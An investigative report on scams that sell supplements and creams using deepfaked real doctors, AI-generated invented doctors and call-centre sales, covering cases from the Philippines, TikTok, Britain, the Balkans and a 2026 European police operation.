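Philippine sellers were using Belo's image long before the lotion ads. In November 2022 a Facebook page posted part of a 2019 interview with her to sell a whitening serum for underarms. Belo had endorsed a laser treatment called Angel Whitening Laser, and VERA Files found that the sellers had edited the video to read "Angel Whitening Serum". Two months later at least nine videos promoted an egg mask with altered clips of Belo and several actresses. In one of the original clips, according to VERA Files, Belo was holding shampoo and conditioner. Some of the pages spelled her name with Greek letters that look like Latin ones, perhaps to avoid automatic searches.

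Other sellers did not use a known doctor. In early 2023, VERA Files flagged four posts promoting a scar remover called "Dr. Manila Crocodile Scar Removal Serum". People in medical dress presented it, and the sellers said that it would clear any scar in under a month and that dermatologists recommended it. The crowd of happy customers shown holding Dr. Manila bags on one website were actually people in Vietnam who had been buying discounted Apple products. The Philippine regulator had warned against the serum in October 2022.

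VERA Files published view and comment counts for all of these, which allows a rough comparison with the cloned voices.

| Product | Date | Method | Posts counted | Views | Comments per 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underarm serum | November 2022 | Edited interview with Belo | 1 | 43,000 | 1.4 |
| Egg mask | January 2023 | Altered clips, pages in Belo's name | At least 9 | 1,191,300 | 4.4 |
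| Scar remover | January–February 2023 | People in medical dress | 4 | 729,000 | 5.1 |
| Whitening lotion | January 2025 | Cloned voices | 1 | 777,000 | 2.7 |

The single lotion ad drew more views than all four scar posts together, but its viewers commented only about half as often. Neither number shows which method sells more, and only the sellers have the sales figures that would. Views depend heavily on how much an advertiser spends, VERA Files may have chosen the lotion ad because it was so popular, and comments can be warnings or fakes planted by the seller. The table does show that people in costume could reach a very large audience without a cloned voice.

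*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of the field, says a copied face or voice is dangerous because it lets misinformation "borrow from existing clinical authority". That describes the lotion ad, but it applies equally to the egg mask pages and Craythorne's impostors, because a name and a photograph are enough to borrow someone's authority. 2 Minute Medicine's *Deepfake doctors and counterfeit injectables erode patient safety*, published in September 2026, argues that deepfakes needn't be perfect because familiar cues such as white coats and examination rooms persuade viewers. If so, an actor in a white coat should also be fairly persuasive.

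AI seems to matter more for controlling what the doctor says. The makers of the underarm ad had to find footage of Belo discussing something close to their product, and then change a word. With a cloned voice, the lotion sellers could write any speech they liked and replace it whenever they wanted. AI can also disguise a stolen video, as in James's case, so that the doctor and her followers take longer to notice. In Recuvia's case, Waldman's face was unaltered, and the first of her followers to see it recognized her.

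The seller also no longer needs a real doctor's face. In *Deepfake doctors are selling sketchy health products*, Media Matters had already reported on TikTok videos in which deepfake doctors approved a fat-burning cream. Which? found no AI-made doctors in the ads it described in 2025. The next year, in *Deepfake doctors used to peddle weight-loss patches*, it reported two YouTube ads with fake endorsements, one of which showed people who appeared to be AI-generated.

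The best-documented example is in *Fake AI doctors used to promote one-star antifungal treatment*, published by William Summers on 27 October 2026. It describes dozens of Facebook ads for a gel pen against nail fungus. In one, a man in a blue medical uniform dismisses ordinary creams and oils. The wall chart behind him is titled "ANOTOLMARY FOOT" and shows a foot with four toes. In others, a woman introduced as "Dr L" says the pen is cheaper and more effective than rival products. The advertiser was running more than 200 ads on Meta's platforms at the time. Its website claimed more than 50,000 satisfied customers on Trustpilot, where Summers found two reviews, both with one star. He couldn't find the pen on Australia's register of approved medical products.

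Summers had firmer evidence of AI than anyone in the earlier cases. He ran the videos through SynthID Detector, which looks for an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools put in their output, and it confirmed that the videos were made or edited with Google AI. VERA Files exposed the lotion ad by finding the original footage, and Which? advises shoppers to search for an ad's pictures elsewhere on the web. Neither method works for a doctor generated from scratch, because there is no original to find. A video made with another company's software would also have no Google watermark, and it might not contain a visible error like the foot with the wrong number of toes.

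## Invented doctors and copied academics on TikTok

The February 2026 analysis includes an invented doctor who sold hair oil on TikTok (Incident 1359). The evidence that AI made her is much weaker than the evidence Summers had for the nail fungus videos. The AI Incident Database later added Incident 1397, in which someone had turned a real professor's conference speech into a sales pitch for menopause supplements, and its editors marked the two entries as similar. Nothing published suggests that the same people were behind both, but they used much the same sales method, in which someone with apparent authority talks about health or beauty and then directs viewers to a link on the account's profile page.

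### One woman, three life stories

In March 2025 Media Matters, an American media monitoring group, described a set of TikTok accounts that seemed connected because they used the same formats and often promoted the same products. Nearly every username combined a few wellness buzzwords. One account, Holistic Health Finds, showed a woman whom it presented at different times as a doctor, as someone who used to model for Victoria's Secret, and as married to the top-earning plastic surgeon in Korea. She ended the videos by urging viewers to buy the account's batana oil, which she said made hair grow. According to Media Matters, no research supported that claim. Other figures also changed identity from account to account, with roles including a doctor and the sister of the actress Zendaya's stunt double.

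The sellers therefore gave several reasons to listen to her, and being a doctor was only one of them. They may have been testing which story sold the most oil.

The account Wellness Welfare made its fertility pitch without a doctor, using slideshows to sell supplements from a brand named Hey Girl. Some opened with a couple embracing in a hospital bed, with captions about their trouble conceiving and a diagnosis of polycystic ovary syndrome (PCOS), a hormonal condition that is among the most common causes of infertility. The last slide showed the supplement that had supposedly helped. Media Matters judged that AI had made nearly all the pictures of people in the slideshows it reproduced. allAfrica's *The Algorithm Will See You Now* (2026), an analysis from Kenya, opens with a later TikTok video in which a man, apparently a doctor, kept recommending herbal supplements for PCOS. The writer became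 suspicious because of the man's unnatural movements and the odd shadows around him.

Media Matters said the woman selling batana oil was almost certainly a deepfake, based on a reverse image search. The search found the same image of her, in nearly the same clothes and position, in material from other creators and brands. Those matches are good evidence against her life stories but weaker evidence of AI, because a seller could also have dubbed stock footage of an actress or stolen a real influencer's video, and either would have produced similar results. The fixed pose fits a ready-made avatar, a digital presenter that reads out a customer's script, but Media Matters did not identify an avatar service or report testing the videos.

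In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1359*, Atherton lists voice cloning among the technologies involved, although Media Matters never mentions a copied voice.

By 10 March, six days after the article appeared, all the accounts in it were gone from TikTok. Media Matters noted this but didn't say whether TikTok had removed them or their owners had deleted them. It didn't identify the owners or find any customers, so there is no documented loss.

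### Doctors who only nodded

Media Matters had been writing about this kind of selling since 2021. That year, accounts promoting weight-loss supplements added their products to other people's before-and-after videos. Some reused the same clip of a doctor nodding and smiling, as if in response to the weight loss.

Two years later, *Deepfake doctors are selling sketchy health products on TikTok* (Little, 2023) described split-screen videos by merchants on TikTok Shop, the app's built-in marketplace. One half of the screen showed a product apparently working, most often a fat-burning cream or a tooth whitener. In the other half, a doctor silently gestured approval. Together the videos had well over 10 million views.

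The evidence of AI is stronger in these older videos than in Incident 1359. The edges of the faces flickered, and some of the doctors wore scrubs embroidered with the names of real doctors who are popular on TikTok but had different faces. One of those real doctors is Dana Brems, whose double looked like the singer Selena Gomez. Little inferred that the merchants had downloaded the real doctors' videos and laid other faces over them. Recuvia's ad instead kept a real dermatologist's face and gave her a different identity.

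Little also found that all the products came from China and that the accounts led to a single TikTok Shop store tied to one company. TikTok took a share of each sale, so it earned money from the videos it hosted.

### Checking a doctor who doesn't exist

The security company ESET found the clearest proof of a ready-made avatar. Its researchers in Latin America identified more than 20 TikTok and Instagram accounts on which supposed gynaecologists, dietitians and other professionals recommended supplements, usually from a corner of the screen. They traced one, a supposed gynaecologist with 13 years of experience, to an app's avatar library. Such apps turn short footage of a person into an avatar, so the face may well belong to a real model who agreed to appear in the library and doesn't know how her image is being used. ESET's article is undated, but the OECD's *AI Deepfake Misinformation on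 TikTok Impersonates Health Experts* (2025), an entry in another incident monitor, mentions the warning on 11 April 2025, five weeks after the Media Matters article.

Another of these doctors praised a "natural extract" as better than Ozempic, a drug known for weight loss. The link led to an Amazon page that described the product as "relaxation drops" or "anti-swelling aids". The sellers made the medical claim only in the video, which would make the listing look harmless to anyone at Amazon who checked it.

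Facebook pages posing as Australian doctors showed more ordinary signs of being fake. Jackson (2025), in *AI doctors targeting Australians on Facebook*, an article for the fact-checking desk of the news agency AAP, examined the page of a "Dr Garcia" of Melbourne, whose portrait had two left arms, a hand with six digits and unreadable lettering on the coat. The cover photo came from a group of doctors in Philadelphia, and Facebook's information on the page showed that someone in Hong Kong ran it. The portrait on a second page came from a stock library that labelled it as AI-generated. A third page, for a "board-certified sex therapist" in Sydney, had managers in Nigeria, Afghanistan and Mozambique.

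Jackson then looked for the names in the national register, which must list every legitimate practitioner in Australia, and found none of them. This check doesn't depend on how good the picture is. In *Fake AI doctors endorse weight loss patches on social media*, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact made a similar check by asking Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital trust, about doctors who supposedly worked there. The trust replied that nobody by those names did.

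Viewers can check a supposed doctor with a register or an employer only if the video gives a name and a place. The woman with the batana oil seems to have given them nothing to look up. A register would not have exposed the fake Emma Craythorne accounts in the bee venom case either, because searching for her name would have seemed to confirm the ad.

The larger collections of fake doctors date from 2026. In January, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, identified more than two dozen accounts that featured synthetic medical professionals and had over 8.5 million followers or subscribers in total. One of these doctors, "Dr. Valentine", told his audience to soak their feet in hydrogen peroxide before bed to reset the immune system. When Taylor Coffman, who writes about health, objected to the advice, a relative texted back that "this is a doctor and you're not".

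Science Feedback's *Beware of AI-generated doctors giving health advice on social media* (2026) describes 18 TikTok accounts that its fact-checkers found within hours by searching for "doctor advice" and following the app's suggestions of similar accounts. A detection tool generally rated the speech in the videos as probably AI-generated. Some of the faces belonged to real people, including the weight-loss doctor Garth Davis and the two orthopaedic surgeons who host the podcast *Talking With Docs*. Most of the accounts had several hundred thousand followers, but most weren't obviously selling anything.

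Science Feedback suspects that the people running the accounts were building an audience to make money from later. TikTok pays some creators directly if they have at least 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the past 30 days and post videos longer than a minute. Several of the accounts had many times the required number of followers, and the videos that Science Feedback analysed were long enough. An account with a large following can also be sold. These motives are plausible, but Science Feedback doesn't show that any of the 18 accounts received a payment or was sold.

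On Instagram, selling was more common. *AI-generated Doctors are Selling you Unauthorised Products on Instagram* (2026), by the Spanish fact-checkers Maldita.es, covers 25 invented doctors with more than 397 million views. Sixteen of them sold products with supposed health benefits, and three had the blue badge meant to show that Meta has verified the holder's identity. The difference from TikTok could easily come from how each team searched, so it doesn't establish that Instagram's fake doctors are more commercial.

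Two other figures from 2026 cover more than fake doctors. Maldita.es' *From Doctors to Healers* (2026) covers 232 Facebook accounts with 81.5 million followers, but only 37 posed as doctors in their profiles, while others posed as grandparents or healers. Just over a third of the 232 used doctor characters in their videos. The Next Web's *AI-generated ‘doctors’ peddling fake cures on TikTok are a ‘huge danger’* reports a study by Hallam, a British marketing agency, of 1,198 widely viewed health videos on TikTok. AI-generated content appeared in 40 percent of them, and in 84 percent of those that came up in a search for "health tips". These percentages presumably include videos that have AI-generated images but no fake doctor.

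### A children's doctor on "thermometer leg"

On 11 August 2025 a colleague emailed David Taylor-Robinson, a professor at the University of Liverpool who specialises in children's health and inequality, to ask whether he knew he was on TikTok. Taylor-Robinson did not use the app. An account called @better_healthy_life had altered footage of him at a conference held by Public Health England, then the government's public health agency, so that he seemed to be talking about menopause. In one video he appeared to explain "thermometer leg", supposedly the habit of sticking a leg out from under the blanket on hot nights.

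Full Fact's *How academics are being deepfaked on TikTok and Instagram to promote supplements* (2025) is the main account of what happened. The Guardian's *AI deepfakes of real doctors spreading health misinformation on social media* (2025), published the same day, adds that there were 14 videos of the academic, one of which made him appear to swear and make misogynistic remarks. Full Fact says he had really been discussing the north-south divide in health at the conference, while The Guardian says he had been discussing vaccination. The makers also used footage of him giving evidence on child poverty to a parliamentary committee in May 2025.

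At the end of the thermometer leg video, the fake professor recommended a "natural probiotic" from a company called Wellness Nest and said that women he worked with often reported better sleep and fewer hot flushes within weeks. A probiotic normally contains live bacteria, but the four ingredients he named were turmeric, black cohosh, moringa and DIM, a plant compound. Full Fact found that the endorsement was false but did not check the health claims.

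The evidence of manipulation is much stronger here than in Incident 1359. The original footage exists, and the man in it says he never spoke those words. Duncan Selbie, the former head of Public Health England, gave Full Fact similar confirmation about eight menopause videos that used his likeness on the same account. He called his double "an amazing imitation" and its content "total nonsense". Three American researchers whose faces appeared in other TikTok posts, the urologist Michael Eisenberg, the stress specialist Aditi Nerurkar and the psychologist Mary-Frances O'Connor, also said the videos were fake. So did Sean Mackey, a professor of anaesthesiology at Stanford.

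Full Fact judged some of the others by appearance. It found what looked like deepfakes of the sleep scientist Matthew Walker on X, the nutrition author William Li on YouTube, and Tim Spector and the late Michael Mosley, two well-known British commentators on diet, on Facebook. The @better_healthy_life account also had a crude video in which the Russian economist Natalia Zubarevich seemed to discuss menopause in an accent that switched between American and British.

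*Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* describes the use of Taylor-Robinson, a children's doctor, to sell menopause products as a "deliberate mismatch" between the expert's field and the topic. There is a mismatch, but there is little sign that the deepfakes' makers intended it. Selbie's videos came from the same conference as Taylor-Robinson's, which suggests that somebody found one batch of usable recordings and worked through it. Full Fact notes that doctors who have been filmed on popular podcasts are obvious targets, presumably because the recordings are long and clear. Zubarevich isn't a health expert of any kind, so the makers can hardly have been considering specialisms in that case.

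By the time it disappeared, the thermometer leg video had more than 365,000 views, 7,691 likes and 459 comments. Two viewers recognised the symptom in themselves, writing "OMG that's so me" and "Exactly what I'm going through". A third showed interest in buying, writing "It sounds good to try these but expensive". If the comments are genuine, some viewers took the professor seriously, but none of these three said they had bought anything. Viewers also bookmarked the video 2,878 times, and some may have meant to come back to the recommendation. Taylor-Robinson said that a friend's wife had almost believed the video until her daughter told her it was obviously fake.

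The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1397* is based on The Guardian's article and a short summary of it, and doesn't include Full Fact's report. It is dated 11 August 2025, the day of the colleague's email, so the videos must be older. Among those harmed, it names only Taylor-Robinson and omits Selbie and the American researchers, much as the lipedema entry omits Karen Herbst.

### Six weeks of complaints

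The university's communications staff reported the videos to TikTok, which replied that it had found no violations. Taylor-Robinson and his children then reported them too. A couple of days later, TikTok told the family that the videos did break its guidelines and that it would restrict their visibility and stop recommending them, but it left them up. The Guardian quotes him as saying it was absurd that TikTok had at first considered some of the videos acceptable, "because I was in all of them and they were all deepfakes".

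The Health Foundation, a British charity that funds Full Fact's health work (as Full Fact discloses), heard about his trouble and contacted Full Fact on his behalf. Full Fact emailed TikTok on 24 September, about six weeks after the colleague's email, and TikTok then permanently banned the account. TikTok blamed the delay on a moderation error and said the videos had broken its rules on impersonation and misinformation.

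One email from a fact-checking organisation achieved more than a professor, his family and a university press office had together. Similarly, TikTok took down the fake videos of the American researchers after Full Fact asked about them, and the same thing happened with Science Feedback's list. These cases can't show how often an ordinary report succeeds, because an outside organisation stepped in each time and videos that TikTok deletes quickly rarely get news coverage.

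TikTok's own figures, which it cited in its reply to Science Feedback, look much better. According to its enforcement report for the third quarter of 2025, 99.3 percent of the violating content it removed was taken down before anyone reported it, as was more than 98 percent of the harmful misinformation it removed. Both percentages cover only content that TikTok eventually removed, so a fake doctor that its systems miss and nobody reports doesn't lower either of them. Taylor-Robinson's entire dispute fell within that quarter, and his videos belong to the small remainder that users had to report.

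TikTok told Science Feedback that it had removed the accounts that violated its rule against impersonation. That rule plainly covers a copy of Garth Davis, but it is less clear what happened to any account on the list with an invented doctor, who impersonates a profession rather than an actual person. TikTok had other grounds for acting, since its guidelines also prohibit harmfully misleading content and require creators to label AI-generated videos, which the accounts generally did not do.

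### What a link to Wellness Nest proves

The videos on @better_healthy_life led to the website of Wellness Nest, an American supplements company. Its products include the probiotic and shilajit, a dark ooze from the Himalayas. Wellness Nest uses affiliate marketing, paying outsiders to bring in customers.

Shopify, which sells software for online shops, describes how affiliate marketing usually works. The affiliate receives a link with their own code and posts it on a website or social network. When a customer clicks the link and buys something, the system records which link they used, the shop confirms the purchase, and the affiliate gets a commission, typically between 5 and 50 percent of the price. Zenbioni, a shilajit seller with no known connection to Wellness Nest, offers influencers 20 percent and selected partners up to 30 percent. It credits the affiliate for purchases made within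 30 days of the click.

If one in every thousand people who saw the thermometer leg video had spent $50, and the affiliate's share was 20 percent, the video would have earned its maker about $3,650. The buying rate and order size are invented, and Wellness Nest's real commission may be different, but earnings on that scale could help explain why somebody would make 14 videos of one professor.

The arrangement also separates the person who makes the false claim from the company that ships the product. The affiliate pays for the video and risks losing the account, while the company pays only when a sale comes in and profits whether or not the affiliate was honest. A company can therefore benefit from deepfakes without ordering any, or even knowing about a particular one.

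Many of the links that Full Fact found on deepfake accounts went directly to Wellness Nest's shop, which proves where the makers were sending viewers. Some contained "?ref=" followed by a code, a common way of tracking referrals, so it's likely that somebody expected a commission. But Full Fact couldn't confirm that the codes belonged to the company's programme, and they don't show that anyone bought anything or got paid. The account names are even weaker evidence. The Guardian described WellnessNest UK, a Facebook account that posted apparent deepfakes, as a linked British outlet, but Full Fact warned that an account can use the company's name without the company running it.

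Wellness Nest told Full Fact, "These affiliate accounts are 100% unaffiliated with Wellness Nest." This is confusing, since the company calls the accounts affiliates while denying that they are. It also sent a blog post it had written after the French newspaper *20 Minutes* reported similar videos in July 2025. In the post, it said that it had never used AI-generated content or paid celebrities, that its rules forbid affiliates to exaggerate, and that it asks them to take down posts that break the rules. It added that it was a small team and couldn't monitor affiliates around the world.

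Even if both statements are true, the company could still have paid commission on sales from the fake professor. Full Fact asked whether the links belonged to its programme, whether they had produced sales, and whether it had ever dropped an affiliate for posting deepfakes. Wellness Nest didn't answer, nor did it answer a question about one of the online guides to earning commission with such videos. A small team may well be unable to monitor every affiliate in the world, but it should be able to look up a handful of referral codes, which shops use to work out whom to pay. If another firm manages some of the affiliates, which Full Fact could not rule out, Wellness Nest might have to ask that firm for the names.

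By early 2026, some of the people sending customers to Wellness Nest had apparently stopped copying known experts. *Fake Doctors on Social Media* (2026), a briefing by the Polish fact-checking group Pravda Association, describes at least 30 profiles of previously unknown "experts" in countries including Poland, Italy, Germany, France and the United Kingdom. The experts often looked like the same few people under new names and nationalities. They mainly sold shilajit, and many of their links had the same "?ref=" pattern. Pravda Association considers affiliate marketing the most probable explanation, but Wellness Nest denies this.

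## Nationally known doctors in Europe and the companies behind the products

Nobody has traced the sellers of the lipedema cream, and Wellness Nest denies any connection with the accounts that sent it customers. In Incident 1338, one of the five health cases in Atherton's February analysis, reporters traced the ads to a registered company with published financial accounts.

### Eyedrops from a member of parliament

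The doctor in the ads was Vladimir Dobričanin, a well-known surgeon and member of parliament in Montenegro. According to Balkan Insight's *Celebrity Endorsement?* (2025), an article by the investigative network BIRN, he first heard of the ads when an elderly woman asked him where she could buy the eyedrops he had endorsed. He then found a video of himself online that he said someone had "very crudely" altered with AI. On fake Facebook and Instagram profiles, he also appeared to recommend remedies for rheumatism, constipation, impotence, prostate problems and parasites.

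Sponsored ads for the remedies linked to the website of Limited Charm, which sold them at steep discounts. Montenegro's business registry lists the company as Digital Edge, with an address in the town of Tuzi. In 2024 Digital Edge had revenue of more than €1.6 million and a net profit of €75,637, less than 5% of revenue. BIRN doesn't say how the rest was spent, or how much of the revenue came from products sold with Dobričanin's face. Digital Edge didn't answer BIRN's questions.

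The links, the registration and the accounts are findings, but the claim that Digital Edge made or ordered the videos is only an allegation. An outside affiliate could have made them and collected a commission. However, investigations in 2021 and 2023 had already described fake endorsements as one of the company's methods, so by 2025 it almost certainly knew about the problem.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1338* (2026), whose only source is BIRN's article, is less precise about who did what. It lists Limited Charm and Digital Edge as separate alleged users of the AI, although they are the same business. It adds a third, Nearest Edge, a supposed cryptocurrency trading platform promoted with fabricated stories about public figures in Montenegro and Bosnia and Herzegovina. BIRN reports no connection between Nearest Edge and Digital Edge, despite their similar names.

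Dobričanin went to the police and complained to the platforms. He says Facebook and Instagram replied that it wasn't up to them to assess what is legal, and then "only blocked me from receiving further information about the fake profiles". The article includes no response from Meta.

Andreja Mihailović, who heads Women4Cyber Montenegro, told BIRN that such ads often lead to servers abroad, beyond the reach of Montenegrin authorities. The people who made the videos may be out of reach too, but the company selling the products had a Montenegrin address. BIRN reports no official action against the company.

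Police statistics probably miss most sales of this kind. In 2025, 42 people in Montenegro reported falling for online scams to the police, with total losses of around €300,000. The average loss of about €7,000 looks much more like investment fraud than eyedrop sales. Buyers who lose a small sum on a useless remedy may not think the loss worth reporting, or may not realise that the doctor never recommended the remedy.

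### Four more borrowed reputations

Atherton added a similar Swedish case, *Incident 1242* (2025), to the AI Incident Database shortly before the period his February analysis covers. The next batch included three more: *Incident 1451* (2026) from Albania, *Incident 1452* (2026) from Kosovo and *Incident 1405* (2026) from London.

| Entry | Name or face used | Product | Platform | Date in the entry | Who exposed it |
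|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1242 | Agnes Wold and Anders Tegnell | Supposed health products | Facebook | 9 June 2025 | Stockholm police |
| 1451 | Skënder Brataj | A "miracle" cream | Facebook | 30 June 2025 | The newspaper Gazeta Tema |
| 1338 | Vladimir Dobričanin | Eyedrops and other remedies | Facebook, Instagram | 24 December 2025 | BIRN |
| 1405 | Guy's and St Thomas' hospital trust | Weight-loss patches | Facebook, TikTok | 9 January 2026 | The trust |
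| 1452 | Spiro Qirko | "Hyper Caps" for high blood pressure | Facebook | 25 March 2026 | The news site Kallxo |

The Swedish sellers used two of the country's most familiar doctors. Tegnell was the state epidemiologist during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Wold is a professor who debunks health myths on a radio programme. In May 2025, Wold and the programme began to get emails about her supposed advice on "vascular cleansing". One sender asked whether to stop taking their medicine.

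The Stockholm police said that the fraudsters used AI to imitate real people and then stole viewers' card details. Some victims reported large charges they hadn't authorised. There may therefore have been no real product behind the Swedish ads, whereas Beth Holland did receive her cream.

The Albanian case is the closest match to the lipedema cream. It also involved a cream promoted on Facebook, and it used the face of a doctor whom the audience had reason to trust. The video misused the likenesses of Brataj, an emergency physician, and the journalist Blendi Fevziu. According to the entry, some people believed it and contacted or visited the emergency services to ask for the treatment, presumably because Brataj works there. The entry doesn't specify what the cream was supposed to cure and mentions no buyer, so the documented harm is the emergency services' lost time.

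Kallxo, in Kosovo, has somewhat better evidence that AI was used. A detection tool rated the video of Qirko, an Albanian cardiologist, as likely AI-generated. Qirko and Ilir Topi, the journalist shown with him, both denied taking part. Hyper Caps had no marketing authorisation in Kosovo, which makes selling it there illegal, according to the AI Incident Database's longer extract from Kallxo's article. The extract also includes part of a web address with what look like campaign codes and a reference to a Facebook feed. Someone was apparently tracking which posts brought in visitors, but the codes don't show who.

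The London case is different because the videos seem to have shown invented doctors, presented as staff of a real hospital trust, and not real doctors. The entry describes the videos as depicting clinicians from Guy's and St Thomas' NHS Foundation Trust and counts those clinicians among the people harmed. But the trust stated in *Fraudulent weight loss videos on social media* (2026) that the people named and pictured were not its staff.

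Parts of that hospital were invented too. Full Fact noticed a sign for the "Bermondasy" Wing and an accident and emergency department labelled "Accident Bresicinency (ABE)". Google's chatbot Gemini detected Google's invisible watermark in one of the two videos Full Fact checked. The other showed the logo of the Mayo Clinic, the American hospital group, above a sign for a "merntal hesalth clinic". Together, the watermark and the misspellings are the strongest evidence of AI in any of the five cases.

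The same sellers, or others with the same idea, soon ran patch ads with another hospital's name and logo. King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust (2026) warned about the ads on 13 February 2026. When Which? found the Guy's and St Thomas' logo in a YouTube ad later that year, the hospital said that as soon as one such scam came down, another appeared. BBC News had approached the company and a doctor claiming to be behind the patches, but got no response.

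### Why sellers want a local face

In his May 2026 survey, Atherton observed that the same scam template can work across borders but often relies on someone familiar to the local audience. The sellers can keep the product, the web page and most of the script, and replace only the person. Tegnell's face is very useful to them in Sweden but probably of little use in Albania, where Brataj's would work much better.

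The Albanian and Kosovan videos pair the doctor with a journalist, so they look like ordinary television interviews. This pairing matters more than the doctor's specialism. Prishtina Insight's *Albanian Speaking Journalists, Doctors, and Artists Targeted in AI-Driven Health Scams* describes another fake in which Fevziu interviews the neurosurgeon Mentor Petrela about a technique for restoring eyesight in seven days. Petrela isn't an eye doctor, but viewers who know him from television may remember only that he is an eminent doctor.

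Scammers also have plenty of footage of television doctors to copy. A global platform's automatic checks may do little to protect doctors who are famous only in one small country. Meta may well not include an Albanian emergency physician in its facial recognition checks.

A famous doctor is more likely to hear about the fraud and can publicly deny involvement. Petrela reported the video to the police, Fevziu disowned the fakes on his own programme in January 2026, and the German television doctor Eckart von Hirschhausen went to court over the use of his likeness. But denials can come too late for buyers. The AI Incident Database lists a Croatian case from August 2024, involving the immunologist Stipan Jonjić, in which a woman reportedly bought the product after seeing the ad. The Facebook page behind the ad had an Indonesian name, "Sepenuhnya alami" ("completely natural").

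AI makes it easier to fabricate statements by local doctors, but much of this trade doesn't use it. Between January 2025 and January 2026, Kallxo's fact-checkers identified more than 220 items of medical misinformation, of which 83 were made with AI. The rest include older kinds of fabrication, such as the quotations that sellers of anti-parasite products invented and attributed to the endocrinologist Ilir Alimehmeti.

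### A network with 400 product names

On 12 May 2026, authorities from 15 countries acted together against a group that used real and invented doctors to sell supplements across Europe. The main official account is *Takedown of criminal group selling fake medicines and supplements to mislead seriously* (2026) from Eurojust, the European Union's agency for cooperation between prosecutors. Eurojust hosted the joint investigation by Romania, Hungary, Poland, Bulgaria and Moldova. Montenegro was not among the 15 countries, and nothing published connects Digital Edge to the group.

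The group allegedly sold supplements under more than 400 names as cures for serious illnesses. Eurojust says the products have similar ingredients and no effect on the body, although laboratories had yet to analyse the stock seized in Hungary and Romania. When a product drew too many complaints, the group relaunched it under a new name, so a customer who searched for that name would not have found the old complaints.

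*Raids on the counterfeit dietary supplement ring* (Tobias, 2026) quotes at length a fuller description of the group by DIICOT, the Romanian prosecutors' organised crime directorate. The group had four tiers. The company at its centre presented itself as an affiliate marketing business and recruited large numbers of online sellers. It trained them on its platform, sometimes for a fee, to create fake social media accounts that looked legitimate and escaped detection. The ads used the names and pictures of well-known Romanian doctors, along with invented specialists, invented satisfied customers and the logos of public institutions.

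Neither Eurojust nor the DIICOT statement names the company. The Moldovan police called the operation "Wolf of Everad" in IGP's *Destructurarea unui grup infracțional, care înșela victime cu boli grave*. Everad is a Ukrainian affiliate marketing firm that Romanian journalists had investigated five years earlier in Recorder's *The dietary supplement mega-scam*. The name strongly suggests that investigators were looking at the same business, but it doesn't prove anything against the firm.

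### One sale, from the ad to the parcel

Recorder's reporters studied Everad and a Russian competitor, Leadbit, by going undercover as affiliates and ordering products as customers. One of the products was Detonic, a herbal powder sold as a cure for high blood pressure. AIN.UA (2021), a Ukrainian technology site, summarised their findings that March. Much of what the reporters described matches the prosecutors' 2026 account.

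The sale starts when an affiliate signs up on the network's platform and chooses a product. Leadbit offered affiliates $20 per order for Detonic. The platform supplied invented doctors, ready-made web pages, photographs, testimonials and access to translators. One photograph appeared under five doctors' names: Andrei Savinski in Romania, Armando Rossi in Italy, Patrick Zwanger in Germany, and two others in Portugal and Hungary.

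Next, the affiliate has to find patients. Many of the ads ran beneath articles on real Romanian news sites, through agencies that paid the site for every click. One agency, MGID, advised its clients which counties to target for diabetes, varicose veins or erectile dysfunction. Somebody with diabetes might finish an article about pensions, see a headline about a discovery that had stunned doctors, and click on it without noticing that it was an ad. The page that opened could have the Ministry of Health's logo and an invented quotation from Alexandru Rafila, a prominent Romanian doctor.

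On the page, the customer fills in a short form with a phone number and clicks "Order". The lipedema ad had to persuade Holland to pay. Probably the most important difference here is that the fake doctor only has to get a phone number, and a person then persuades the customer to buy.

The call comes quickly, within half an hour in one of Recorder's tests. A woman who had worked in a call centre in Chişinău, the Moldovan capital, told Recorder that her screen showed the customer's details next to a script. She phoned about 200 people a day, most of them elderly, while a supervisor listened in at random. She was supposed to say she was a doctor and tell customers to replace their prescribed medicine with the supplement. She walked out after two weeks, when a woman with diabetes said her blood sugar had gone up after four packs and the script required selling her six more.

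Unlike a video, a caller can also respond to a customer's worries and objections and decide how many packs to push. Mărioara Achim, a 52-year-old with heart problems, bought six packs of Detonic for 500 lei (about €100 at the time) after the salesman described this as a special offer. He told her to stop taking her blood pressure tablets, and she began to feel ill. She told him this when he called again about another promotion, but he urged her to carry on, and she did. Her blood pressure then rose until she couldn't get out of bed. After ten days she stopped taking Detonic and went back to her prescribed treatment.

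A courier delivers the parcel. The papers with Recorder's order listed the sender as Multitude Wealth LP, at a London address shared by many other firms, so an unhappy customer would have struggled to work out whom to complain to. Calling the salesperson back didn't help either, because software disguised the number and the call went to a stranger.

The affiliate gets the commission, and the network keeps the customer's phone number for the next offer. Recorder found that a Romanian company set up by two Ukrainians who ran Everad had three employees and a turnover of 67 million lei (more than €13 million) in 2019. Its manager, Ion Dombrov, said outside webmasters created the ads and the company emailed them when it found an inappropriate one. Wellness Nest made a similar argument about its affiliates. But the platform Recorder entered supplied the false experts and patients itself, which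 makes it much harder to blame the affiliates.

Dombrov also claimed that the company had stopped selling the supplements in Romania. Shortly afterwards, the reporters ordered one on a website promoting the company's products and got a sales call within half an hour.

The method had changed only a little by 2026. The ten suspects in Moldova, aged between 19 and 33, allegedly made their calls from home, in Romanian, Polish, Hungarian, English and Bulgarian. Radio Moldova's *Four call centers in Chisinau* describes another case of this kind of selling. Police searched four call centres, where more than 80 people worked, and detained six people. Some of the supplements sold there had expired.

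### Reconciling the official figures

Europol, the European Union's police agency, published its own figures a few days after Eurojust. These figures, reported in The Brussels Times' *Europol helps dismantle €240m counterfeit medicine network across Europe* (2026), differ from Eurojust's in two places.

Eurojust counted 113 searched locations, while Europol counted 138 searches in the same six countries. The agencies may have counted different things. In Bulgaria, prosecutors reported more than 30 searches of homes, offices and vehicles, according to BTA's *International Operation Targeting Network Selling Fake Medicines and Supplements Ongoing in Bulgaria*, while the news site Fakti.bg reported searches at just over ten premises. If Europol included vehicles and repeat searches and Eurojust counted only addresses, Bulgaria alone could account for most of the difference of 25.

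The agencies also disagree about how long the group has been active, which is harder to explain. Eurojust and DIICOT date its activity from 2019, but Europol said it had lasted nearly two decades. The shorter period probably covers the conduct under criminal investigation, and the longer one the history of the people or companies involved. Recorder found that the Romanian company linked to Everad dates from 2016, which makes a start before 2019 plausible. Nobody has published evidence of activity going back to around 2007, so 2019 is the safer date.

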